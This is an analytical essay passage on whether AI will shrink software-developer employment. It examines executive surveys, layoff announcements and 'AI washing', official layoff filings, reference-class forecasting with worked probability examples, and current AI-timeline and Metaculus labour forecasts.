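Surveys that count firms can make the expected losses seem much larger than surveys that count jobs. Rework, a software vendor, reports that 99 percent of chief executives in a survey by the consultancy Mercer expected AI to reduce headcount within two years. Mercer surveyed 825 senior executives. For a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, summarised by News Quantified, researchers surveyed 750 finance chiefs at US firms and found that 44 percent planned AI-related job cuts. The researchers calculated that these cuts would total about 502,000 jobs across the economy in 2026, or 0.4 percent of all jobs, and that roughly half would be white-collar. Both findings can be true, because a company that plans to cut one job in 250 still expects cuts.

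| Who answered | When | Horizon | What they expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | June 2026 | 20 years | 71% fewer jobs, 5% more |
| AI experts | Published April 2025 | 20 years | 39% fewer jobs, 19% more |
| Economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, top forecasters and the public | October 2025 to February 2026 | 2030 | A small fall in labour force participation |
| McKinsey respondents | Mid-2025 | One year | 32% expected cuts; 14% reported them |
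| McKinsey respondents | Mid-2026 | One year | 39% expect cuts |
| Chief executives | 2026 | Two years | 99% expect cuts of some size |
| US finance chiefs | 2026 | One year | 44% plan cuts, totalling 0.4% of jobs |

### Block, Snap and Intuit

Layoff announcements, unlike surveys of expectations, involve actual job losses, but the company supplies the reason and may have a motive for blaming AI. Attributing job cuts to AI when they have other causes is called *AI washing*. Narayanan and Kapoor think it explains the best-known software layoffs of 2026. They compared three announcements with what reporters and employees said afterwards.

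In February the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, wrote that AI had made a new way of working possible, with "smaller and flatter teams". But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there who turned down a 75 percent raise offered to keep her, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.

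Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason. But an activist investor had just campaigned for the company to cut costs, and Snap has lost money every full year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the jobs were in its augmented-reality division, and they covered many kinds of role. If AI had been the reason, one would expect Snap to have cut programmers across the company instead.

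Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists connected the two. Intuit's chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing layers of management and jobs that consisted largely of coordination.

Narayanan and Kapoor found the same pattern in every story they examined about AI layoffs in software engineering. Their evidence shows that AI was not the whole reason for the cuts at Block or Snap, but it doesn't rule out that AI played a part. A company with too many employees might cut more jobs because it has better tools. Outside engineering, Salesforce cut thousands of customer-service jobs in favour of AI agents, according to Fortune (2025).

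Most executives who have cut jobs because of AI seem to be acting on a forecast. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, which Tom's Hardware dates to December 2025. Twenty-one percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39 percent had made small or moderate ones. Only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had already put into use. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at Forrester, says that nine out of ten companies preparing such layoffs have no tested AI application ready to take over the work.

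Narayanan and Kapoor take the tenfold gap as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. That seems right, but forecasts that overestimate job losses can still cause people to lose their jobs. If an employer dismisses an engineer because it expects an agent to do her work next year, she has lost her job because of AI, or at least because of a prediction about it. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, the firm may have to hire again.

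Angelo (2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Eighty percent of the companies had reduced their workforce, but the reductions did not correlate with higher returns.

### What employers write on official forms

New York State requires employers to file a notice before a mass layoff. Since March 2025 the form has had a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers who tick it must name the technology, according to The National Law Review. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 the coffee company Nespresso had ticked it. If the filings are accurate, AI affected 46 of about 25,000 workers, or 0.2 percent.

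Investors may like to hear in a press release that AI has made a firm leaner, but the same explanation on a government form could bring bad publicity or new regulation. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) reports that Sarah Rodehorst, who runs the layoff-management company, told Bloomberg there was "real reputational risk" in explicitly blaming AI. The true share in New York is therefore probably above 0.2 percent, but it could hardly be as high as the press releases suggest unless nearly every employer filled in the form misleadingly.

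Companies' denials that AI caused layoffs deserve as much suspicion as their claims that it did. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2025 that 14,000 job cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", though he had warned earlier that year that Amazon would need fewer employees because of AI. Intuit's chief executive also had reason to reassure the staff who remained.

### How large the announced layoffs are

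Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) reports 1.8 million layoffs and discharges in August 2026 and 1.6 million in September. The monthly average for AI-attributed layoffs is about 0.3 percent of the September total.

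That comparison slightly understates AI's role, because many of the 1.6 million layoffs are routine and would happen in any economy, such as when seasonal jobs end or employers fire people for poor work. But even in May 2026, when employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts, those cuts equaled only about 2.4 percent of 1.6 million.

The May figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts US employers announce. Its AI totals vary widely from month to month. Employers cited AI for 1,265 cuts in October 2026 and 20,992 in November, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That brought the year's AI total to 142,393, or 21 percent of all announced cuts.

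Companies blame AI for one in five of the job cuts they announce, but these make up less than 1 percent of all layoffs, so a headline giving only the first figure would mislead most readers. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, down 41 percent from 2025 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). That is about 63,000 a month, or some 4 percent of the layoffs in the official survey.

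The technology industry announced 178,450 cuts, up 16 percent from a year earlier, while the national total fell. This is the part of Challenger's data most relevant to software engineers, but it includes recruiters and salespeople at technology companies and excludes engineers at banks and retailers. In November, employers outside technology mentioned AI more often. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes the firm's Andy Challenger as saying that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now tying AI to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

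Layoffs remain rare across the economy. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, puts the October layoff rate at 1 percent of jobs, near its historic low. Openings rose that month by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both among the fields that seem most exposed to AI. One month of data isn't a trend, and openings don't always lead to hires.

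### Why people might expect too many losses

An AI that can do an engineer's tasks can't necessarily replace the engineer. Some technologists assumed otherwise when they rated whole occupations for Frey and Osborne, and executives who cut jobs before their AI works are the clearest recent example of the mistake. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, thinks chief executives are especially prone to it because they can build a quick prototype but don't see the 90 percent of the work that turns it into a finished product. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey mostly avoided the mistake. They expected AI to improve greatly by 2030 but the labour force to change little.

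A second suspicion is that technologists predict too many job losses because they understand the technology better than the demand for people's work. Hinton's advice about radiologists fits that explanation well, but Pew's figures generally don't, because the AI experts were much less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs. The experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers and lawyers, though, whose work few of them know first-hand, and one told Pew that truck drivers would probably be gone in "10, 20 years". Nobody can check those forecasts until the 2040s. In METR's 2025 trial, economists overestimated the time AI would save programmers by as much as machine-learning experts did, so training in economics didn't make their forecasts more accurate.

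There is good evidence that employers have a commercial interest in dramatic claims. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 percent of US hiring managers admitted that they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because stakeholders respond better to it than to talk of financial trouble. Companies that sell AI have an obvious motive too, but there is much less evidence that it changes their forecasts. Warning that a product could put millions out of work advertises how powerful the product is, but it also invites regulation. Amodei may simply believe his own warnings. Among Pew's AI experts, 63 percent of those in private companies expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 55 percent of those at universities. That difference is small and concerns optimism about AI in general.

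Layoffs are also more visible than new jobs. US employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026, and hardly any of those hires made the news, while a single company's layoff of 4,000 people makes headlines around the world. Psychologists have found that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Pew's results are consistent with this. Its June 2026 poll, taken a few weeks after the record month for AI-attributed cuts, found that pessimism had risen since 2024 even though layoffs overall were rare. But AI had also become far more capable in those two years, which is a good reason to worry more about the next 20 years. A proper test would compare the expectations of people who had read about layoffs with those of similar people who had not.

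News outlets differed in which of Goldman's December figures they emphasised. Alongside the 208,000 layoffs, the bank's economists estimated that construction employment linked to data centres had grown 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022. Fortune put both numbers in its headline. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reported the layoffs but not the construction jobs, though he warned against blaming AI alone for the cuts. The construction jobs matter for estimating AI's total effect on employment, but they are little help to laid-off engineers, because the building work will end and an engineer can't easily become an electrician.

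A year earlier, a survey of Goldman's bankers found that only 11 percent of their clients were cutting jobs because of AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported this in *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs*, whose headline also warned that "the real shock is yet to come". These examples show that a low figure can appear under an alarming headline, but a few articles can't show how often that happens. Some outlets also report good news, as Axios did with October's job openings.

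### Losses that nobody announces

Other causes lead people to expect too few job losses. A firm that decides not to hire has no layoff to announce, and the shortfall among young workers seems to have come from reduced hiring. About 3.4 million Americans quit their jobs in September 2026. If AI led employers to leave one in a hundred of those jobs unfilled, 34,000 jobs a month would disappear without any layoffs, nearly seven times Goldman's monthly average for layoffs. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate that AI's net drag on employment in the affected industries was about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the layoffs it could count.

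Ronnie Walker of Goldman Sachs reviewed the third-quarter 2025 results of nearly every company in the S&P 500. Companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply that year, Fortune (2025) reported. But Walker found no relationship between AI exposure and jobs across the whole economy. Some companies may also have discussed AI because they were already hiring less, which gave them a reason to mention it.

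Large companies' total headcounts are also a poor guide, because many other things affect them. In an S&P Global survey of large enterprises, the share reporting job losses from AI was 8 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. S&P Global also found that 83 percent of the companies in a global stock index had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. Few of those companies can have shrunk because of AI alone, and any cuts that AI did cause would be hard to distinguish from the rest.

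The predicted layoffs may only be delayed. Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace one worker in eleven, and he finds that companies have tended to hold off on automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In a recession, a firm can make cuts that would be hard to justify when sales are growing. Low layoffs in a growing economy would then be a poor guide to later job losses. The United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT appeared, so nobody has yet seen what employers with capable coding agents do when their revenue falls.

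## Turning the historical record into a forecast, and the case that this time differs

Reference-class forecasting starts with how often something happened in similar past cases, then considers what is special about the present one. Most people who predict the end of software engineering instead start with what an AI agent can now do and imagine the consequences.

### Why start from past cases

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the method in the 1970s. Kahneman's best example was a textbook on decision-making that he and some colleagues were writing for Israeli schools. Everyone in the group guessed that it would take about two more years. Kahneman then asked the group's curriculum expert, who had made the same guess, how long similar groups had needed. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken at least seven years, and the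 book took eight. Kahneman called a guess based on the details of one's own project the "inside view" and one based on how similar projects went the "outside view".

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a routine for transport planners. He and two colleagues compared the planned and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Almost nine in ten cost more than planned, and the railways cost 45 percent more on average. British officials have since asked planners to add a margin based on records like these to their estimates. The routine suits railways because governments have built hundreds of them and know what they cost. Far fewer occupations have lost their central task to a machine, and people disagree about which ones those are.

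The best evidence on forecasting world events comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2011. Volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, and the organisers scored their accuracy. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who ran the winning team, found that about an hour of training, including advice to look for comparable past cases, made people noticeably more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute counts people who ranked in the top 2 percent in a year of the tournament as "superforecasters", and cites research showing that they stayed accurate over several years, so luck can't explain their scores. But most of the questions were settled within about a year, so the same skill may not help much in predicting the number of software developers in 2035.

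### A worked example

Suppose the question is whether the Bureau of Labor Statistics will count at least 25 percent fewer software developers in 2035 than in 2025, a fall from 1,717,800 to about 1.29 million or fewer.

One starting point is the rate for all large occupations, which is about 5 percent of jobs in Handel's study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The study's detailed breakdown implies between 6 and 9 percent, so 5 percent may be too low.

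Another starting point is the list of occupations that automation writers had named as at risk. Handel had figures for 26 of them in both 2008 and 2018. Four shrank by at least a quarter: telemarketers, computer programmers, journalists and surgeons. The number of surgeons had been falling since before 2009, probably for reasons unrelated to machines. The rate of such declines is 15 percent with surgeons and 12 percent without them. Software engineers arguably belong on such a list, but with only 26 cases, a single occupation changes the rate by four points.

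The forecaster then adjusts for what is new:

1. Turn the base rate into odds. Five percent is 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.
2. Estimate how much likelier the new evidence would be if a collapse were coming than if it were not. Suppose the answer is three times.
3. Multiply the odds by that number, which gives 3 to 19, and turn them back into a probability: 3 divided by 22, or about 14 percent.

| Starting probability | If the evidence is 3 times likelier before a collapse | If it is 10 times likelier | Needed for even odds |
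|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (large occupations) | 14% | 34% | 19 times |
| 9% (top of the detailed breakdown) | 23% | 50% | 10 times |
| 12% (named occupations, without surgeons) | 29% | 58% | 7 times |
| 15% (named occupations, with surgeons) | 35% | 64% | 6 times |

Step 2 requires judgement. Rising developer employment is weak evidence against a collapse, because teller and translator numbers also held up for years before they fell. We would expect a shortfall among young workers before a collapse, but similar shortfalls followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and the number of developers kept growing for years afterwards, so the current shortfall might justify a factor of two. Agents that finish a day's programming unaided justify a larger factor, since no earlier programming tool could do that.

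Forecasters can easily count the same evidence several times. Longer tasks completed by agents, a rising share of code written by AI and faster research at Anthropic all partly reflect the same improvement in the models. If a forecaster treated them as separate evidence, each tripling the odds, the odds would rise 27-fold and a starting probability of 5 percent would become 59 percent. If they are one piece of evidence, the probability would rise only to 14 percent.

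The loss in this example could also be slow. A fall of 25 percent over a decade is only about 13 percent in the first five years if the pace is even. To lose 25 percent within five years, the near-term loss that many people fear, an occupation has to shrink at a rate of 44 percent per decade. Only one of the 26 named occupations, telemarketers, shrank that fast, which gives a starting probability of about 4 percent. Evidence that multiplied the odds by ten would raise that to 29 percent, and reaching even odds would take a factor of about 24.

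### Reasons the record may not apply

The 669 occupations in Handel's figures all went through the same two decades of the same economy, so they aren't 669 independent cases. The record contains only a few waves of technology: steam and textile machinery, electricity, the mechanisation of farms, computers, and perhaps one or two more. Under a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has happened in none of *n* cases has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening in the next. If we count five waves without lasting mass unemployment, the chance of it in the next is 1 in 7, or about 14 percent. Forecasters know more than the rule assumes, but five reassuring cases can't justify near-certainty about a sixth.

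AI also keeps improving after firms have bought it. A cash machine in 2005 did much the same as one in 1985, and drafting software never took over the design, so tellers and drafters had time to move to the tasks that remained. An engineer who moves from writing code to reviewing it may find within a year that agents review code too. The elasticity model is a similar reason for concern about very large productivity gains.

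Adoption can be faster too. Telephone companies replaced their switchboards one town at a time, while a software firm can give every engineer an agent in an afternoon. AI has spread more slowly outside software. The public forecasting site Metaculus collects forecasts about the US workforce in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. The median forecast is that 52 percent of workers will use AI daily by 2030, and Metaculus puts the figure for May 2026 at 15 percent.

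Wassily Leontief, whose forecast of fewer clerical workers by 2000 came too early, made the most famous argument of this kind in the early 1980s, when he compared human workers to horses. Railways had increased the demand for horses during the 19th century, because horses hauled goods to and from the stations. A forecaster in 1900 who relied on the record of earlier inventions would have predicted more horses. But engines could do everything a horse did for its owner at a lower cost, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 21 million in 1900 to about 3 million in 1960.

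In *Software Engineers Are Not Horses*, a blogger answers that horses only carried and pulled, while people also specify, check, persuade and teach. Cheaper code also makes new software worth building, and engineers can use AI tools to do better work, as horses never could with engines. The blogger accepts one bad precedent, the British handloom weavers. Cheap factory yarn first made their trade boom, and their high wages then made it profitable to build the power looms that ruined them. Software salaries give AI companies much the same incentive. But the blogger argues that the power loom did the weaving by itself, while AI rewards the skill of the person using it.

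That answer works better for people in general than for software engineers. An occupation offers a narrower range of services than a person can, so demand for it can collapse, as it did for horses, while the people in it find other work. The claim that AI rewards skill is also doubtful, since the least experienced developers gained the most in the Copilot trials at Microsoft and two other firms. An agent that works alone also resembles a loom more than the autocomplete tools did. The blogger cites thirty years of growth in teller jobs without mentioning that the number of those jobs has been falling since about 2010.

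### Most forecasters underestimated AI itself

People who distrust the outside view can point to its poor recent record on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who are known for using base rates, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months, which fits how Dario Amodei's 90 percent forecast turned out at Anthropic.

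Some enthusiasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

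Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved its dates several times. It tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than do without it. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Other experts' estimates moved back and forth too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a podcast host who recorded a video on why experts now expected human-level AI later, but opinion had swung back by the time he published it.

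The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of an effect that large by November had been under 4 percent even in their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

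The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

The November revision relies heavily on one assessment of one company, and the forecasters said they had written it quickly and could not yet explain why their model had been wrong. Most of their simpler methods still pointed to 2027 or 2028. These are now serious forecasts, and people who dismissed the last round as technologists' exaggeration were mostly wrong about the technology.

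However, they are not forecasts of layoffs, even though two of the definitions mention firing people. A company that would rather fire its engineers than give up AI can still keep both, and will if the engineers add more value than they cost.

### Separate track records for AI and for jobs

A forecaster who was right about AI may still be wrong about employment. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that the forecasters with the best reputations on AI earned them on technical questions. Kokotajlo's year-by-year forecast from 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and agents. Nardo finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Computing power and test scores follow fairly smooth trends that a forecaster can extend, but politics and culture have no similar trends,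 and Nardo groups the economy with them.

Geoffrey Hinton was partly right about image analysis but wrong about radiologists. Frey and Osborne underestimated the technology, yet their readers still expected too many job losses. People can therefore underestimate AI and still overestimate the job losses it causes, so a forecaster can't correct for underestimating AI by simply predicting more unemployment.

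Every job forecast that anyone has been able to check against outcomes concerned machines that did part of a job. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the next forecasts will concern AI that can do a whole job, and the reassuring record of earlier forecasts will be weaker evidence.

A forecast can estimate AI progress and its effect on jobs separately, then combine them. Let *p* be the chance that AI soon matches experts at nearly all office work, *a* the chance that developer employment falls by a quarter by 2035 if it does, and *b* the chance that employment falls that much if it doesn't. The overall chance is *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*. The table assumes that *b* is 10 percent, and its values of *a* are also assumptions.

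| | *a* = 30% | *a* = 60% | *a* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 14% | 13% | 17% | 21% |
| *p* = 50% | 20% | 35% | 50% |

Economists gave the Forecasting Research Institute a 14 percent probability of very rapid AI progress by 2030. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range for white-collar automation before 2028 is 50 percent, though the two groups described somewhat different kinds of AI. Someone who fully accepts the November revision could still arrive at a figure between 20 and 50 percent, depending on what they think employers and customers would do.

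### Current forecasts of employment

Experts disagree most about that last question. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts in its survey disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

The institute asked people how likely they thought three scenarios for 2030 were. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses every freelance software engineer, as well as clerks, paralegals and customer service agents. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the slow one 39 percent, while superforecasters gave the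 slow one 45 percent. They answered before March 2026, and AI agents now often finish a day's work, so the slow scenario already looks too slow for software.

Even in the rapid version, the economists did not expect work to collapse. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median forecast for labour force participation was 59.1 percent in 2030, down from 62.6 percent in 2025, and 55 percent in 2050. They attributed about half of the decline by 2050 to AI, which comes to some 10 million jobs. They were very unsure, and a typical 80 percent range for 2050 ran from 45.5 to 61 percent. To explain why they expected no collapse, some noted that electricity and the personal computer took decades to have their full effect on productivity, and others pointed to shortages of power and chips.

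Metaculus is more useful for software engineers because it has questions specifically about developers. The table gives its forecasts as of 5 December 2026, all compared with 2025.

| | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers, median | −1.4% | −6.7% | −10.4% |
| Software developers, middle half of the forecast | −6.5% to +2.5% | −21.9% to +5.3% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| Engineers, a separate group, median | – | +3.7% | +4.9% |
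| All US jobs, median | 0% | −0.9% | −2.2% |

These forecasters expect a moderate loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 10 percent more developers by 2035, while Metaculus gives less than a one-in-four chance of growth of at least 5 percent. The Metaculus range also implies roughly a one-in-three chance that the number of developers falls by 25 percent or more by 2035, and somewhat less than a one-in-four chance that it does so by 2030. Getting from the worked example's 5 percent starting point to one in three would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about nine. Starting from 12 or 15 percent, the evidence would need to multiply them by only three or four. The Metaculus forecast is therefore reasonable if developers belong with the occupations that machines threatened, but bold if the right comparison is with all large occupations.

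Metaculus also asked forecasters to suppose that AI stopped improving on benchmarks. Their median forecast for total US employment in 2035 was then a rise of 0.7 percent instead of a fall of 2.2 percent, which suggests that they attribute most of the decline they expect to AI. They still expect developers' median hourly wage to be about 4 percent higher in 2030 than in 2025, presumably after inflation, and unemployment among new graduates to reach 9.5 percent. Both forecasts fit a market in which firms keep experienced engineers and hire few beginners.

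One of the site's professional forecasters, Ľuboš Saloky, expects total employment to fall by about 11 percent by 2035, according to *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Another, Patrick Molgaard, thinks displacement may be slower than the technology would allow. He points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although their work was effectively obsolete. This example is not very reassuring, because losing half the jobs in five years is twice the near-term loss considered above, and film had been giving way to digital cameras for years before 2010. It better fits the pattern of the tellers and drafters, a long delay followed by a fast fall.

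Nobody can yet judge how accurate these forecasts are, because the earliest Metaculus questions about jobs concern 2027 and the Forecasting Research Institute's questions concern 2030. Only 45 people have forecast the number of developers in 2030. Metaculus warns that these questions run longer than its usual ones, so its good general record may not carry over. Among forecasts that have come due, the closest comparison is McKinsey's survey, in which employers overestimated AI-related headcount cuts by a factor of more than two.

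### Lessons for a forecaster

A forecast should date the technology and the job losses separately, because Hinton's error came from combining the two. Todd's rule of thumb, that a company leader's "six months" may mean anything up to 18, is a fair correction to the date for the technology but doesn't help with the date for job losses. It also matters how carefully someone made the forecast. Ben_West reads Hinton's line about radiologists as an "offhand remark" and warns against treating such remarks by machine-learning researchers as economic forecasts.

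Forecasts should count neighbouring occupations together. A 2008 prediction that programming jobs would collapse would have been right about computer programmers but wrong about the people who make software as a whole. For the same reason, a question about software developers in 2035 should specify how to count them if employers change their job title. Metaculus does this by keeping the 2025 classification.

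Forecasters should treat an official projection as the middle of a wide range. The Bureau of Labor Statistics badly underestimated both the fall in programmer jobs and the growth in fast food jobs, so its projection of 10 percent growth for developers could be far off in either direction.

Tellers and drafters lost ground when people could get the work done without them. In software, the sign to look for would be firms getting working systems from agents without involving an engineer, but nobody publishes a good figure for how many do.

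Hiring is a better early signal than headcount, because firms often shrink an occupation by not replacing people who leave, as banks did with tellers. The survey that Metaculus uses to settle its questions is especially slow to show a change, because it pools three years of responses. If firms dismissed large numbers of developers in late 2029, the May 2030 figure would show only part of the fall.

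It helps to decide in advance what would change the forecast. The number of bank tellers looked stable for thirty years, and a forecaster who waited for certainty would have noticed the decline well after it began. Metaculus gives only a one-in-four chance that the number of developers will be more than 6.5 percent lower in 2027 than in 2025. A fall that large would be a good reason to move a long way towards the pessimists, especially since the count smooths out sudden changes. Growth of 2 or 3 percent would be a much weaker reason to move towards the optimists, because earlier growth in the number of translators did not last.
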